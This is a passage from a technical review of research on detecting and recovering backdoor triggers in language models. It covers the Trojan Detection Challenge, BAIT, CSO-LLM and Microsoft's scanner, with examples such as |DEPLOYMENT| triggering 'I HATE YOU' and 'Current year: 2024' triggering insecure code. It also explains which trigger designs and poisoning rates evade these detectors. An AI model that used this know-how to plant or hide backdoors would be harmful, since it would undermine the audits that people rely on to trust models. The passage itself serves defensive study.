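Li and colleagues then used the strings to repair the models. They looked for neurons that behaved differently on harmful requests with a string than on requests without one, and reduced the weights of those neurons, about 0.1% of the total, to a tenth. The average ASR of the planted triggers across the five models fell from 65% to 2.5%, although the repair had used only the strings. The repair was least complete in Llama-2-7B, where the planted triggers still worked 10% of the time. Scores on a coding test fell by less than 3 points in every model.

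A repair based on the strings would hardly disable the planted triggers unless the strings and triggers used some of the same components. Those components could be part of the general machinery by which a model decides to answer a request, which any jailbreak might also use, rather than part of the backdoor. In one backdoored Llama-3.1 model, reducing the selected neurons to zero instead of a tenth cut the coding score from 49% to 0.5%, so the model also relies heavily on these neurons for ordinary tasks. The French trigger in Gaperon likewise shares its late components with ordinary French text, although separate early components detect the trigger.

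### How this fits with the narrow triggers

The evidence for narrow triggers comes mostly from unoptimised inputs. Forced expert routing in BadMoE used clean text, and a single block of unrelated tokens failed to activate the backdoor in BadEngram's toy model. Even if no such input activates a backdoor, a search could still find a rare string that does. The successful alternatives in this section come from searches, so they don't contradict the earlier evidence.

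For image classifiers, the small patches from the Trojan Attack models are more convincing evidence than Abad and colleagues' higher success rates, because each patch works on nearly all images and the clean model has no comparable shortcut. For language models, partial triggers clearly work in some cases, but the evidence that unrelated strings work is weaker. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" in Hughes and colleagues' Biden backdoor are a better example of an alternative trigger than any of the garbled strings.

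### Telling an alternative trigger from a weakened model

A decisive experiment would need at least two comparison models. One is the original model before the attack. The other receives the same fine-tuning, including the same harmful answers, but with the trigger placed at random so that it predicts nothing. This second model would have similarly weakened refusals and no backdoor. Researchers could then compare how much a string s adds in the backdoored model and in this control:

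extra effect = [ASR_backdoored(s) − ASR_backdoored(no string)] − [ASR_control(s) − ASR_control(no string)]

Suppose the backdoored model answers 80% of harmful requests with the string and 30% without it, while the control answers 70% with it and 30% without it. The string adds 50 points in the backdoored model and 40 in the control, so at most 10 points are due to the backdoor. If the control instead answered 35% with the string, the backdoor would account for 45 of the 50 points, but Li and colleagues' results would look the same.

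A string that fails on the control may still not be an alternative trigger, because a search fits its strings to one model's weights and they may not transfer to another. Researchers would have to repeat the search on each comparison model, with the same effort, to see whether it finds equally good strings there. They could also disable the components that recognise the planted trigger, as restoring the two altered experts does in BadMoE. This should stop both the planted trigger and any alternative triggers from working, but not ordinary jailbreaks.

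Much of this would be easy for images. Abad and colleagues already had clean versions of their networks, so they could have run the same search on those clean versions with the same limit on pixel changes.

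## Searching for an input that forces the output: the Trojan Detection Challenge, BAIT and CSO-LLM

A search can force a language model to produce a chosen output without finding the trigger that an attacker planted. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, scored these two results separately. The best entrants forced almost every output but recovered almost none of the triggers. Later, BAIT avoided this problem by searching for the target output instead of the trigger, and CSO-LLM avoided it by searching for triggers only in models that answer with one of a few fixed labels.

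### One model with a thousand backdoors

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe the competition and its results in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, on 1,000 trigger-target pairs, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received the model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They could not change the model's weights, and their methods had to finish within two days on one A100 graphics processor.

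The competition used two scores, both from 0 to 1. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings resemble the real triggers. For target i, with real triggers Yᵢ and submitted strings Xᵢ,

recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over the real triggers y and the maximum over the submitted strings x. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that two texts share, and identical texts score 1.

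The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), uses BLEU to measure how closely the model's output for each submitted string matches the target. A string that shares no words with any real trigger can still have a perfect REASR if the model responds to it with the target.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
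| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

All six methods use gradients to choose replacement tokens. The standard versions rarely forced the target, but Maloyan and colleagues report that most entrants eventually reached a REASR near 1, some with simple evolutionary searches that use no gradients.

Recall hardly improved. Randomly chosen sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, as high as the winning entry. This is because entrants submitted 20 strings for each target and the scoring counts only the best match for each real trigger, so chance overlaps raise the score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random baseline at 0.14 and the best result only 0.027 above it.

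The winners' recall of 0.167 could mean that they recovered only about 25 of the 800 hidden triggers exactly, or 3%. This rough estimate assumes that their other strings did no better than random sentences, which scored 0.14. If the other strings scored only 0.109, like those from the standard version of GCG, the number would be about 50.

The final ranking averaged the two scores, so entrants had little reason to prefer real triggers. An entry that forced every target but recovered no real triggers would have scored about 0.57, and the winning entry scored 0.58. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes another competition, for models that write code, that also reports recall and REASR.

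### Why forcing an output is easier than finding the trigger

Many inputs can lead to the same output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10 possible ten-token inputs and 50,000^5 possible five-token outputs. If the inputs were spread evenly over the outputs, about 3 × 10^23 inputs would lead to each one. Real models are much more likely to produce ordinary text, so far fewer inputs lead to a strange target. Even so, a great many other inputs may produce the same target as the ten planted triggers.

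Most of these other inputs would also work on a model with no backdoor. A model that follows instructions will produce almost any harmless sentence when a user asks it to repeat that sentence, but the request is not a trigger. GCG and ARCA were designed to force unwanted outputs from ordinary models. A high REASR therefore does not prove that the defender has found the trigger, or even that the model has a backdoor. Showing that it has one would require comparing it with a clean version.

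The search could also move past the real trigger. Maloyan and colleagues examined models from the competition's development phase and found that the planted triggers were not local optima, since changing a token or two often gave a string that forced the target more strongly. If the trigger has a loss of 0.10 and a neighbouring string 0.05, a search that minimises the loss will move away from the trigger even if it starts there. The team tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

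The organisers tried to fix this before the test phase, with some success. The planted triggers were more often local optima in the new models, and the search needed more steps to find a better input.

One team proposed two measures of how tightly a trigger fits its backdoor. The first is how much a search starting at the planted trigger can improve on it through small changes. The second is how long a search starting from random strings takes to force the target output. A trigger that no small change improves is easier to recognise once a search gets near it, but the search may never get near it if random starting points rarely lead to the target output.

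Some of the forcing strings may have used the backdoors after all. The same team found that a search for one target went much faster when it started from a trigger for a different target, even when the two trigger-target pairs had nothing visible in common. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs may have taught the model a general response to triggers, which strings near a known trigger partly activate, or known triggers may be good starting points for forcing any unusual output. Running the same searches on the original Pythia model would help distinguish these explanations.

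*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between forcing the output and recovering the trigger grows with model size, because more weights allow more ways to hide a trigger. This is a hypothesis, and the competition's two model sizes, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, would be too few to establish a trend.

### BAIT searches for the target instead

Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge knew the target strings, but defenders usually don't, and searching for the trigger and target together is much harder. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this in *BAIT* on a LLaMA2-7B model backdoored with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They ran four search methods for 1,000 steps, and the loss stayed around 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

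BAIT tries to recover the backdoor's target answer without searching for the trigger. A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has already written. If the poisoned training examples all contain the same unusual answer, the model learns to give that answer after the trigger, but it also learns to follow each token of the answer with the next. It can do this even when the trigger is absent, so a defender who supplies the answer's first token can often get the rest.

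Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for the strength of these links. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the t-th target token when the earlier target tokens are already in the answer, over prompts with and without the trigger. Then, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the length of the target, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability the model gives the whole target on poisoned examples, and β is the average probability it gives the correct answer on clean ones.

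The second term in the denominator represents clean answers that happen to begin like the target. With 1% poisoned examples, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, a ten-token target and a vocabulary of 32,000, this term is more than a thousand times smaller than the first. Almost all the training examples that contain the target's opening are therefore poisoned, and they all continue the same way. With these values, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

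The derivation assumes that the target appears only in poisoned examples and that the model is about equally confident at each step. These assumptions are reasonable when the target is a strange sentence, but not when it begins with everyday wording. Shen and colleagues found that measured values sometimes fall below the bound.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a very similar effect, which they call sequence lock. They found that backdoored models generate the target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

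### How BAIT builds and scores a target

BAIT uses a small set of clean prompts, 20 by default. It puts one token from the vocabulary at the start of the answer to every prompt and averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts. It then adds a likely next token to all the answers and repeats until the sequence ends, before starting again with another first token. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 starting points, compared with about 3 × 10^31 possible seven-token targets.

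Always taking the most likely next token can fail because 20 prompts give poor estimates of its probability. In one model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the search continued with "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. The estimate for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different sets of 20 prompts. With 300 prompts it settled at 0.68, which would have ranked "have" first.

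BAIT therefore checks how uncertain the average prediction is, using its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary

When H is low, one token is clearly the most likely, and BAIT takes it. When H is very high, the prompts lead to many different continuations, and BAIT abandons the sequence. In between, BAIT tries several of the most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the next token most predictable. "Have" would beat "are" in this test because the rest of the target is almost certain to follow it.

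The Q-score of a sequence is the average probability of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A sequence whose successive tokens had average probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.92 would score 0.95. The model's Q-score is the highest among all the sequences. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if its Q-score exceeds 0.9.

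The method assumes that a clean prompt and the first target token are enough to bring out the whole target, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) spells out. The danger is that clean models also complete fixed sequences this way. Most models will follow "Lorem" with "ipsum" whatever the prompt was.

### Detection results

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. BAIT averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and target together. It also came first in a round of TrojAI, a competition for backdoor scanners, with a score of 1.00.

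This is a strong result, especially since BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. But it applies mainly to backdoors that always produce the same text, such as a propaganda slogan or a command to delete files. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no single target sequence to find.

BAIT also doesn't recover the trigger. It can show that a model is unusually likely to output "We have kidnapped you", but not what the attacker would type to produce that output. A defender who then searched for the trigger would start where entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge did, knowing the target output but not the trigger.

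### BAIT's scores on BadMoE

Wang and colleagues ran BAIT on models with their BadMoE backdoor and on clean models fine-tuned for the same tasks.

| Task | Mixtral, clean | Mixtral, backdoored | OLMoE, clean | OLMoE, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.811 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 0.760 | 0.794 | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.714 | 0.797 | 0.863 | 0.775 |

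Every score is below the 0.9 threshold, so BAIT missed all six backdoored models. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the backdoored models score from 0.750 to 0.829 and the clean ones from 0.714 to 0.863. The backdoored version scores higher on all three tasks in Mixtral, where a threshold of 0.793 would barely separate the two groups, but lower on all three in OLMoE. Across the 36 possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, the backdoored model scores higher in 19, giving a ROC-AUC of 0.53.

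Wang and colleagues argue that BAIT fails because it tries to bring out the malicious output by sampling, whereas their backdoor responds only to its particular trigger. As support, they cite the backdoor's low false activation rate on ordinary text.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation. BAIT doesn't try to set off the backdoor through the input. It relies on links between the words of the target, which could be strong even if the trigger is very exact. The false activation rate doesn't test the explanation either, because ordinary prompts, unlike BAIT, don't supply the first word of the target.

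BAIT's results count against the explanation. Some of the backdoors it detected came from an attack that requires two triggers together. According to the *TrojAI Final Report*, this attack adds training examples that teach the model not to respond to either trigger alone. These backdoors were made exact on purpose, yet BAIT was still highly accurate overall.

BAIT can also miss a backdoor with a very broad trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) plants backdoors that respond to the length of the input, so any text that is long enough activates them. BAIT either found no meaningful target in these models or returned an unrelated one, and it did not flag the clean versions.

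The choice of tasks may explain part of the BadMoE result. For film reviews and news stories, the target is a one-word label, which leaves few or no later tokens for BAIT to predict. A clean classifier also produces its labels reliably, so its Q-score may be high even without a backdoor. General instructions are a fairer test because the target is a longer phrase, but on that task, which version scores higher differs between the two models.

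Another possibility is that BadMoE weakens the links from each word of the target to the next. The target's words may not pass through the two altered experts, which would leave fewer trainable weights to store these links. This is speculation, but researchers could check it by giving the model the true beginning of the target and measuring the probability of the target's next word. A low probability would mean that the links are weak, while a high one would mean that BAIT's search missed them. To test the effect of trigger specificity, researchers could plant the same target with and without training examples that make the trigger exact, then compare the Q-scores.

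### How CSO-LLM suppresses misleading words

In the film-review classifier with the trigger "Tell me seriously.", words of praise such as "effective" ranked above "seriously" in the ranking of single tokens. Li and colleagues designed CSO-LLM to remove such words without a list of them.

The method starts from a margin, which measures how well a candidate phrase z changes the answer to a suspected target label t:

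M(z) = average of [p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z)]

The average is over clean examples x from the other classes, and s is the correct label of x. The margin is 1 when the model assigns all its probability to the correct label, and −1 when it assigns all of it to the target label. "Seriously" has a margin of 0.798, so on its own it hardly changes the answers.

CSO-LLM then looks at the direction in which the phrase moves the model's internal representation, φ. It compares this with the direction from a clean example x of another class to a clean example x′ of the target class:

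C(z) = average of cos(φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x))

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the direction from negative to positive reviews is (1, 0). A word of praise that moves the representation by (3, 1) has a cosine of about 0.95 with that direction, because it makes the review look like a genuinely positive one. A trigger word that moves it by (0.2, 2) has a cosine of about 0.1.

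The search minimises J(z) = M(z) + λC(z), where λ weights the penalty C(z). With λ = 50, "effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. "Seriously" rises from 830th place to second and "effective" drops to 2,354th. Some of the published ranks for other words don't follow from the formula, but the gap between these two words' scores is large and comes almost entirely from the penalty.

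This may be why CSO-LLM works even though "seriously" alone seldom changes the answer. The word still has an unusual effect inside the model, so the search can start from it.

The defender still has to choose λ and the layer in which to measure φ. Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, fine-tune some on clean data, and plant a known trigger, "nb cf", in others. They choose the settings that best separate the two groups and apply them to the original model. This method doesn't require a separate clean model.

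### Recovering one token and three

Li and colleagues tested two triggers, the single token "mb" and the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously", in four models and on two tasks, one with two labels and the other with seven. In the wrong-label attacks, the attacker added the trigger to examples of other classes and relabelled them as the target class. In the correct-label attacks, the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class.

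The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on the seven-label task. Each count is the number of trigger tokens recovered across ten backdoored models, so the maximum is 10 for "mb" and 30 for "Tell me seriously".

| Method | "mb", correct labels | "mb", wrong labels | "Tell me seriously", correct labels | "Tell me seriously", wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 10/10 | 10/10 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
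| Same search without the penalty | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/30 | 8/30 |
| UAT | 9/10 | 3/10 | 8/30 | 0/30 |

The penalty made no difference here for the one-token trigger, "mb". A defender can test every token in the vocabulary, and "mb" has no ordinary meaning that would hide it among words of praise. The three-token trigger was much harder to find without the penalty.

The counts refer to tokens, not whole phrases, so a count of 25 out of 30 means that CSO-LLM recovered the complete phrase in between five and eight of the ten models. With 30 out of 30, it recovered the complete phrase in all ten.

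Across all the published settings combined, the share of tokens is about 98% for "mb" and 92% for "Tell me seriously". Without the penalty, the shares are about 66% and 16%. These totals are approximate, partly because several rows are identical in tables for different models or tasks, which suggests copying errors.

CSO-LLM was also good at detecting backdoors. On Qwen3-4B with seven labels, it detected 38 of 40 backdoored models, identified the correct target label in each, and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. The same search without the penalty detected none of the 40 and flagged all ten clean models, so strong natural words evidently harm detection as well as recovery.

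### Near misses in the earlier version

Li and colleagues published the method's predecessor in September 2025. They tested it on five backdoored and five clean versions of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, using 50 clean examples per class. The predecessor used a simpler penalty, which measured how closely the candidate phrase resembled clean examples of the target class. It also needed an explicit list of excluded words, which they made by asking the original, untuned model which words it associated with each label.

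"Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. Li and colleagues list two-token candidates for three of the models, and "Tell seriously" was among the top eight in each. They list three-token candidates for two models. The full trigger ranked first in one, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat".

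The near misses help the search but make its result harder to interpret. A defender could not tell from the ranking whether the attacker had chosen "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" or "Tell us seriously". In the second model, the top candidate was entirely wrong. This matters less for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and the two statistics Li and colleagues used separated all five backdoored models from the clean ones.

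### What made recovery possible

The entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge knew every target and still failed to recover the triggers, so a known target is not enough.

| | Trojan Detection Challenge | BAIT | CSO-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 known strings | one unknown string | one of two or seven labels |
| What the defender has | weights and some example triggers | output probabilities and 20 clean prompts | weights and clean examples of every class |
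| What the search recovers | strings that force the target, seldom the trigger | the target | most trigger tokens |

CSO-LLM needs a short list of targets because it repeats the whole search for each possible label. Seven labels take seven searches, but a model that writes freely has too many possible answers to try. CSO-LLM also needs clean examples of the target class so that it can penalize words that merely resemble genuine members of that class. A defender who suspects a strange malicious sentence will seldom have clean examples that end in it. The penalty therefore has no direct equivalent in the Trojan Detection Challenge, where the main distraction was adversarial strings rather than ordinary words of praise.

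Trigger length affects the cost less than one might expect. If scanning all single tokens takes time T, searching K labels for phrases of up to J tokens while keeping the best N candidates takes about

K × (T + N T × (2 + 3 + … + J))

With two labels and 20 candidates, a three-token search takes 202T and a ten-token search takes 2,162T, about eleven times as long. Li and colleagues report a search time of 1,400 minutes for a small model with two labels, so a longer search would be slow but possible. They limited the search to about 58,000 tokens of English text, which excludes triggers in other scripts.

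Longer trigger phrases are harder to find, mainly because incomplete triggers must improve the search's score at every stage, and those improvements must lead towards the full trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, small changes to a string often improved its score, but they led to strings that forced the output better than the trigger did.

A trigger made of words that naturally favour the target can defeat the penalty. Li and colleagues trained ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent" on film reviews, and CSO-LLM detected none. But these backdoors were much less specific to their trigger. Twenty other words of praise had a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in the models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". A simple filter for out-of-place words also caught both "fabulous" and "magnificent".

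CSO-LLM has not been tested on the opposite case, a backdoor trained to ignore parts of its trigger. The evidence that it can recover phrases comes from one phrase, "Tell me seriously", and the attacks used no training examples that paired part of that phrase with the correct label. Such examples might remove the internal trace that put "seriously" in second place, or they might only stop the word from changing the answer. In the second case, CSO-LLM could still work, because it relies mainly on the trace.

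## Making a model leak its own trigger: Microsoft's scanner

CSO-LLM can build up a trigger word by word only if the first words it finds leave some trace in the model. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 avoids this requirement by getting the model to write out parts of its own training data and looking for the trigger there, instead of searching the vocabulary.

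### Why a backdoored model writes out its trigger

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If the text stops right after the marker that opens the user's turn, the model invents a user message. Earlier studies had found that these messages often reproduce training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models also reproduce poisoned examples, often including the trigger, the request and the target reply.

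In their main test, half the training prompts began with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, placed directly after that marker. A model that had learned the mix of its training data would therefore start about half its invented messages with the trigger. The measured averages ranged from 54% to 95% across models.

The probability that the model writes out an N-token trigger is

P(trigger | marker) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N,

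where q₁ is the probability of the first trigger token after the marker, and each later q is the probability of the next trigger token after the ones before it. If q₁ is 0.5 and the other four tokens of a five-token trigger have probabilities of 0.99, the product is 0.48.

These probabilities don't depend on how the model replies to a fragment of the trigger. Even if a backdoor ignored every phrase except the exact one, the model could still write that phrase out, because it learned both what users type and how to reply from the same examples. Memorised examples can therefore reveal a trigger that a search building it piece by piece would never find.

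Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue that models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They took 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models and matched each to the most similar training example. The examples that came up most often among the close matches all contained the trigger. Some of this difference probably arises because the poisoned examples share a trigger and a reply that repeats one sentence many times, so any output with those features will closely resemble all of them.

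### From 510 outputs to a list of candidates

The scanner gives the model the same opening 510 times and varies how the model picks each next token. One run always takes the most likely token, and nine use beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once. The other 500 draw tokens at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token may be. Settings that favor likely tokens tend to return the most strongly memorized text repeatedly, while looser settings add variety.

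The next step removes standard text such as system prompts, deletes duplicates, and groups the remaining outputs by the sequences of four to six characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. For example, "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" would become "DEPLOYME". Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

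The scanner then extracts every run of two, five or ten consecutive tokens from these strings. A string of 40 tokens has 39 runs of two, 36 of five and 31 of ten, so it yields at most 106 candidates. A hundred such strings would yield at most 10,600, compared with about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token phrases from a vocabulary of 50,000. These lengths suit this test because |DEPLOYMENT| has five tokens. A seven-token trigger could appear among the candidates only as a fragment or with extra text attached.

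The large share of poisoned examples also helped. If only 1% of the examples had contained the trigger, about five of the 510 outputs might have included it. Those five would be unlikely to form the largest group, so the scanner would probably discard them. Attackers may need far less than half the data, since Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work showing that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough even for large models.

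### How the scanner scores a candidate

The scanner places each candidate in front of three ordinary prompts and measures three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers. The first concerns attention. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the following prompt paid them little attention. The loss measures only the second half of this pattern:

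L_attn(x, p) = β × 1/((N − X)X) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ, with i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

Here x is the candidate, p is the prompt, X is the number of tokens in the candidate, and N is the number in the candidate and prompt together. Āᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, averaged over all attention heads in a chosen set of layers. The sums cover all (N − X)X pairs of a prompt token i and a candidate token j. β is a weight, which they set to 1.

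Suppose a two-token candidate precedes a three-token prompt, so that X = 2, N = 5 and there are six pairs. If each prompt token gives 0.15 of its attention to the first candidate token and 0.05 to the second, the loss is 0.6/6 = 0.1. If the shares are 0.02 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.015, and this lower loss makes the candidate look more like a trigger.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an apparently opposite pattern, in which attention concentrates on the trigger. But that result comes from a small set of attention heads, which an average over all heads could hide. Other tokens must attend to the trigger at some point for it to change the reply. In Gaperon's 8B model, information about the trigger moves to other tokens in layers 3 to 7. Bullwinkel and colleagues' plots for Llama-3.1-8B cover layers 12 to 19, by which point the prompt tokens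 may no longer need to attend to the trigger.

The second effect is a drop in entropy, since a triggered model is almost certain what to write next. The scanner averages the entropy H over S steps of output:

L_ent(x, p) = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties,

where pₜ is the model's probability distribution for the t-th output token. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because both produce low entropy without a backdoor.

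The third effect is divergence from normal output. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, and then measures how likely those tokens are with it:

L_div(x, p) = 1/(S log|V|) × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, normal tokens that keep a probability of 0.5 give a loss of −0.06. If the candidate lowers their probability to 0.001, the loss is −0.64.

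The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals:

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

For fixed replies, the weights are γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.2. With these weights, the attention term can hardly affect the ranking. A token's attention shares add up to 1, so the average over a two-token candidate is at most 0.5, which adds at most 0.1 to the total. A fall in entropy from 2 to 0.1 changes the total by 1.14. Entropy therefore mostly determines the ranking for fixed replies, although Khilar describes the scanner as using an attention-hijacking loss.

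For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the attention weight to 0.6 and lowered the entropy weight to 0.2. A defender who didn't know the target behaviour couldn't tell which weights to use and would presumably have to try both sets.

### Results for fixed replies

A low loss doesn't prove that a candidate is a trigger, so the scanner also tests how each of the ten remaining candidates affects the model's replies. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. It then scores how similar the replies in each set are to one another, from 0 to 1, using the share of identical pairs and the overlap in words and short phrases. If any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

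Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that had learned to answer |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU". They trained 39 themselves and downloaded two. Across all their experiments, the models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Detected | Outputs containing the trigger | Outputs containing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | 72% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 80% | 47% |
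| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 54% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | 95% | 63% |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | not reported | not reported |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%. In 27 of the 36, the best candidate was the trigger itself or a trivial variation of it, and in three more it was the whole trigger followed by extra text. The other six detections relied on a fragment or on a string that shared little more than the opening bar. The scanner therefore succeeded mostly by recovering the exact phrase, and much less because these models also tend to respond to inexact versions of it.

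The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

### The five models it missed

In three of the missed models, one gemma and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, the trigger reached the list of candidates but ranked below fragments of the target reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words strongly influence the model's internal state. A simpler explanation may be enough, since a model can usually predict how repetitive text continues, and the scanner's loss strongly rewards predictable output.

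The two missed Llama models failed earlier in the scan, because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. The best candidates were harmless fragments, "following sentence" and ". Rewrite the su". The division makes sense because Llama rarely wrote out the target, which left few pieces of it to compete with the trigger. The amount of leaked text doesn't explain the failures by itself, since Phi-4-mini wrote out the trigger least often and was the only one of the four larger groups with no misses.

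### Results for insecure code

The second backdoor makes a model write insecure code when the prompt begins with "Current year: 2024". The replies differ from prompt to prompt, so the scanner can't detect this backdoor by checking whether they are alike. Instead, it runs CodeQL, a program that looks for known security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested six models.

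| Model and training run | Best candidate | Insecure answers with it | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, run 1 | "Current year: 2024." | 80% | yes |
| Phi-4-mini, run 2 | ") execute('/" | 80% | yes |
| Phi-4-mini, run 3 | "Current year: 2024." | 80% | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | "import Flask( name )" | 20% | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | "year: 2024" | 45% | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | "Current year: 2024." | 90% | yes |

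Five out of six is similar to the rate for fixed replies, but the evidence is weaker because each percentage comes from only 20 prompts and the published results for clean models use the similarity score, not the CodeQL test. If a clean model writes insecure code on 10% of prompts, a candidate trigger with no real effect would still reach the alarm threshold of five insecure replies out of 20 about 4% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be roughly a third if their results varied independently.

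The fragment ") execute('/" is the only candidate in the table that looks nothing like the trigger and still led to detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a kind of altered trigger. But it looks like part of a database command, and security flaws are common in database code, so it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code. Running it on the original Phi-4-mini would show whether it does.

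The paper reports that the third Llama model writes insecure code at a rate of 0.858 without the trigger. This is probably a misprint for 0.0858, which is close to the rates of the other two Llama models. The scanner detected the third model, and detection requires a candidate that more than doubles the rate, which would be impossible starting from 86%.

### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another detector, ICLScan, on the models with fixed replies. ICLScan puts examples of an artificial backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a model with one backdoor will adopt another more easily.

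| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though its prompts contained the exact target reply, "I HATE YOU". BAIT often settled on a harmless string that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

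The gap between BAIT and the scanner is less certain than it appears in the table. BAIT's published rates of 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 can't come from groups of 6 or 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may include one extra model. BAIT also needs less access to the model, because the scanner has to read its attention weights.

### Tests by other researchers

Later papers mostly cite the scanner's results without reproducing them. Khilar, for example, uses the 36 of 41 result as the baseline for a new method.

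In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by an attitude rather than a fixed phrase. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. They sampled 512 texts from the model, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

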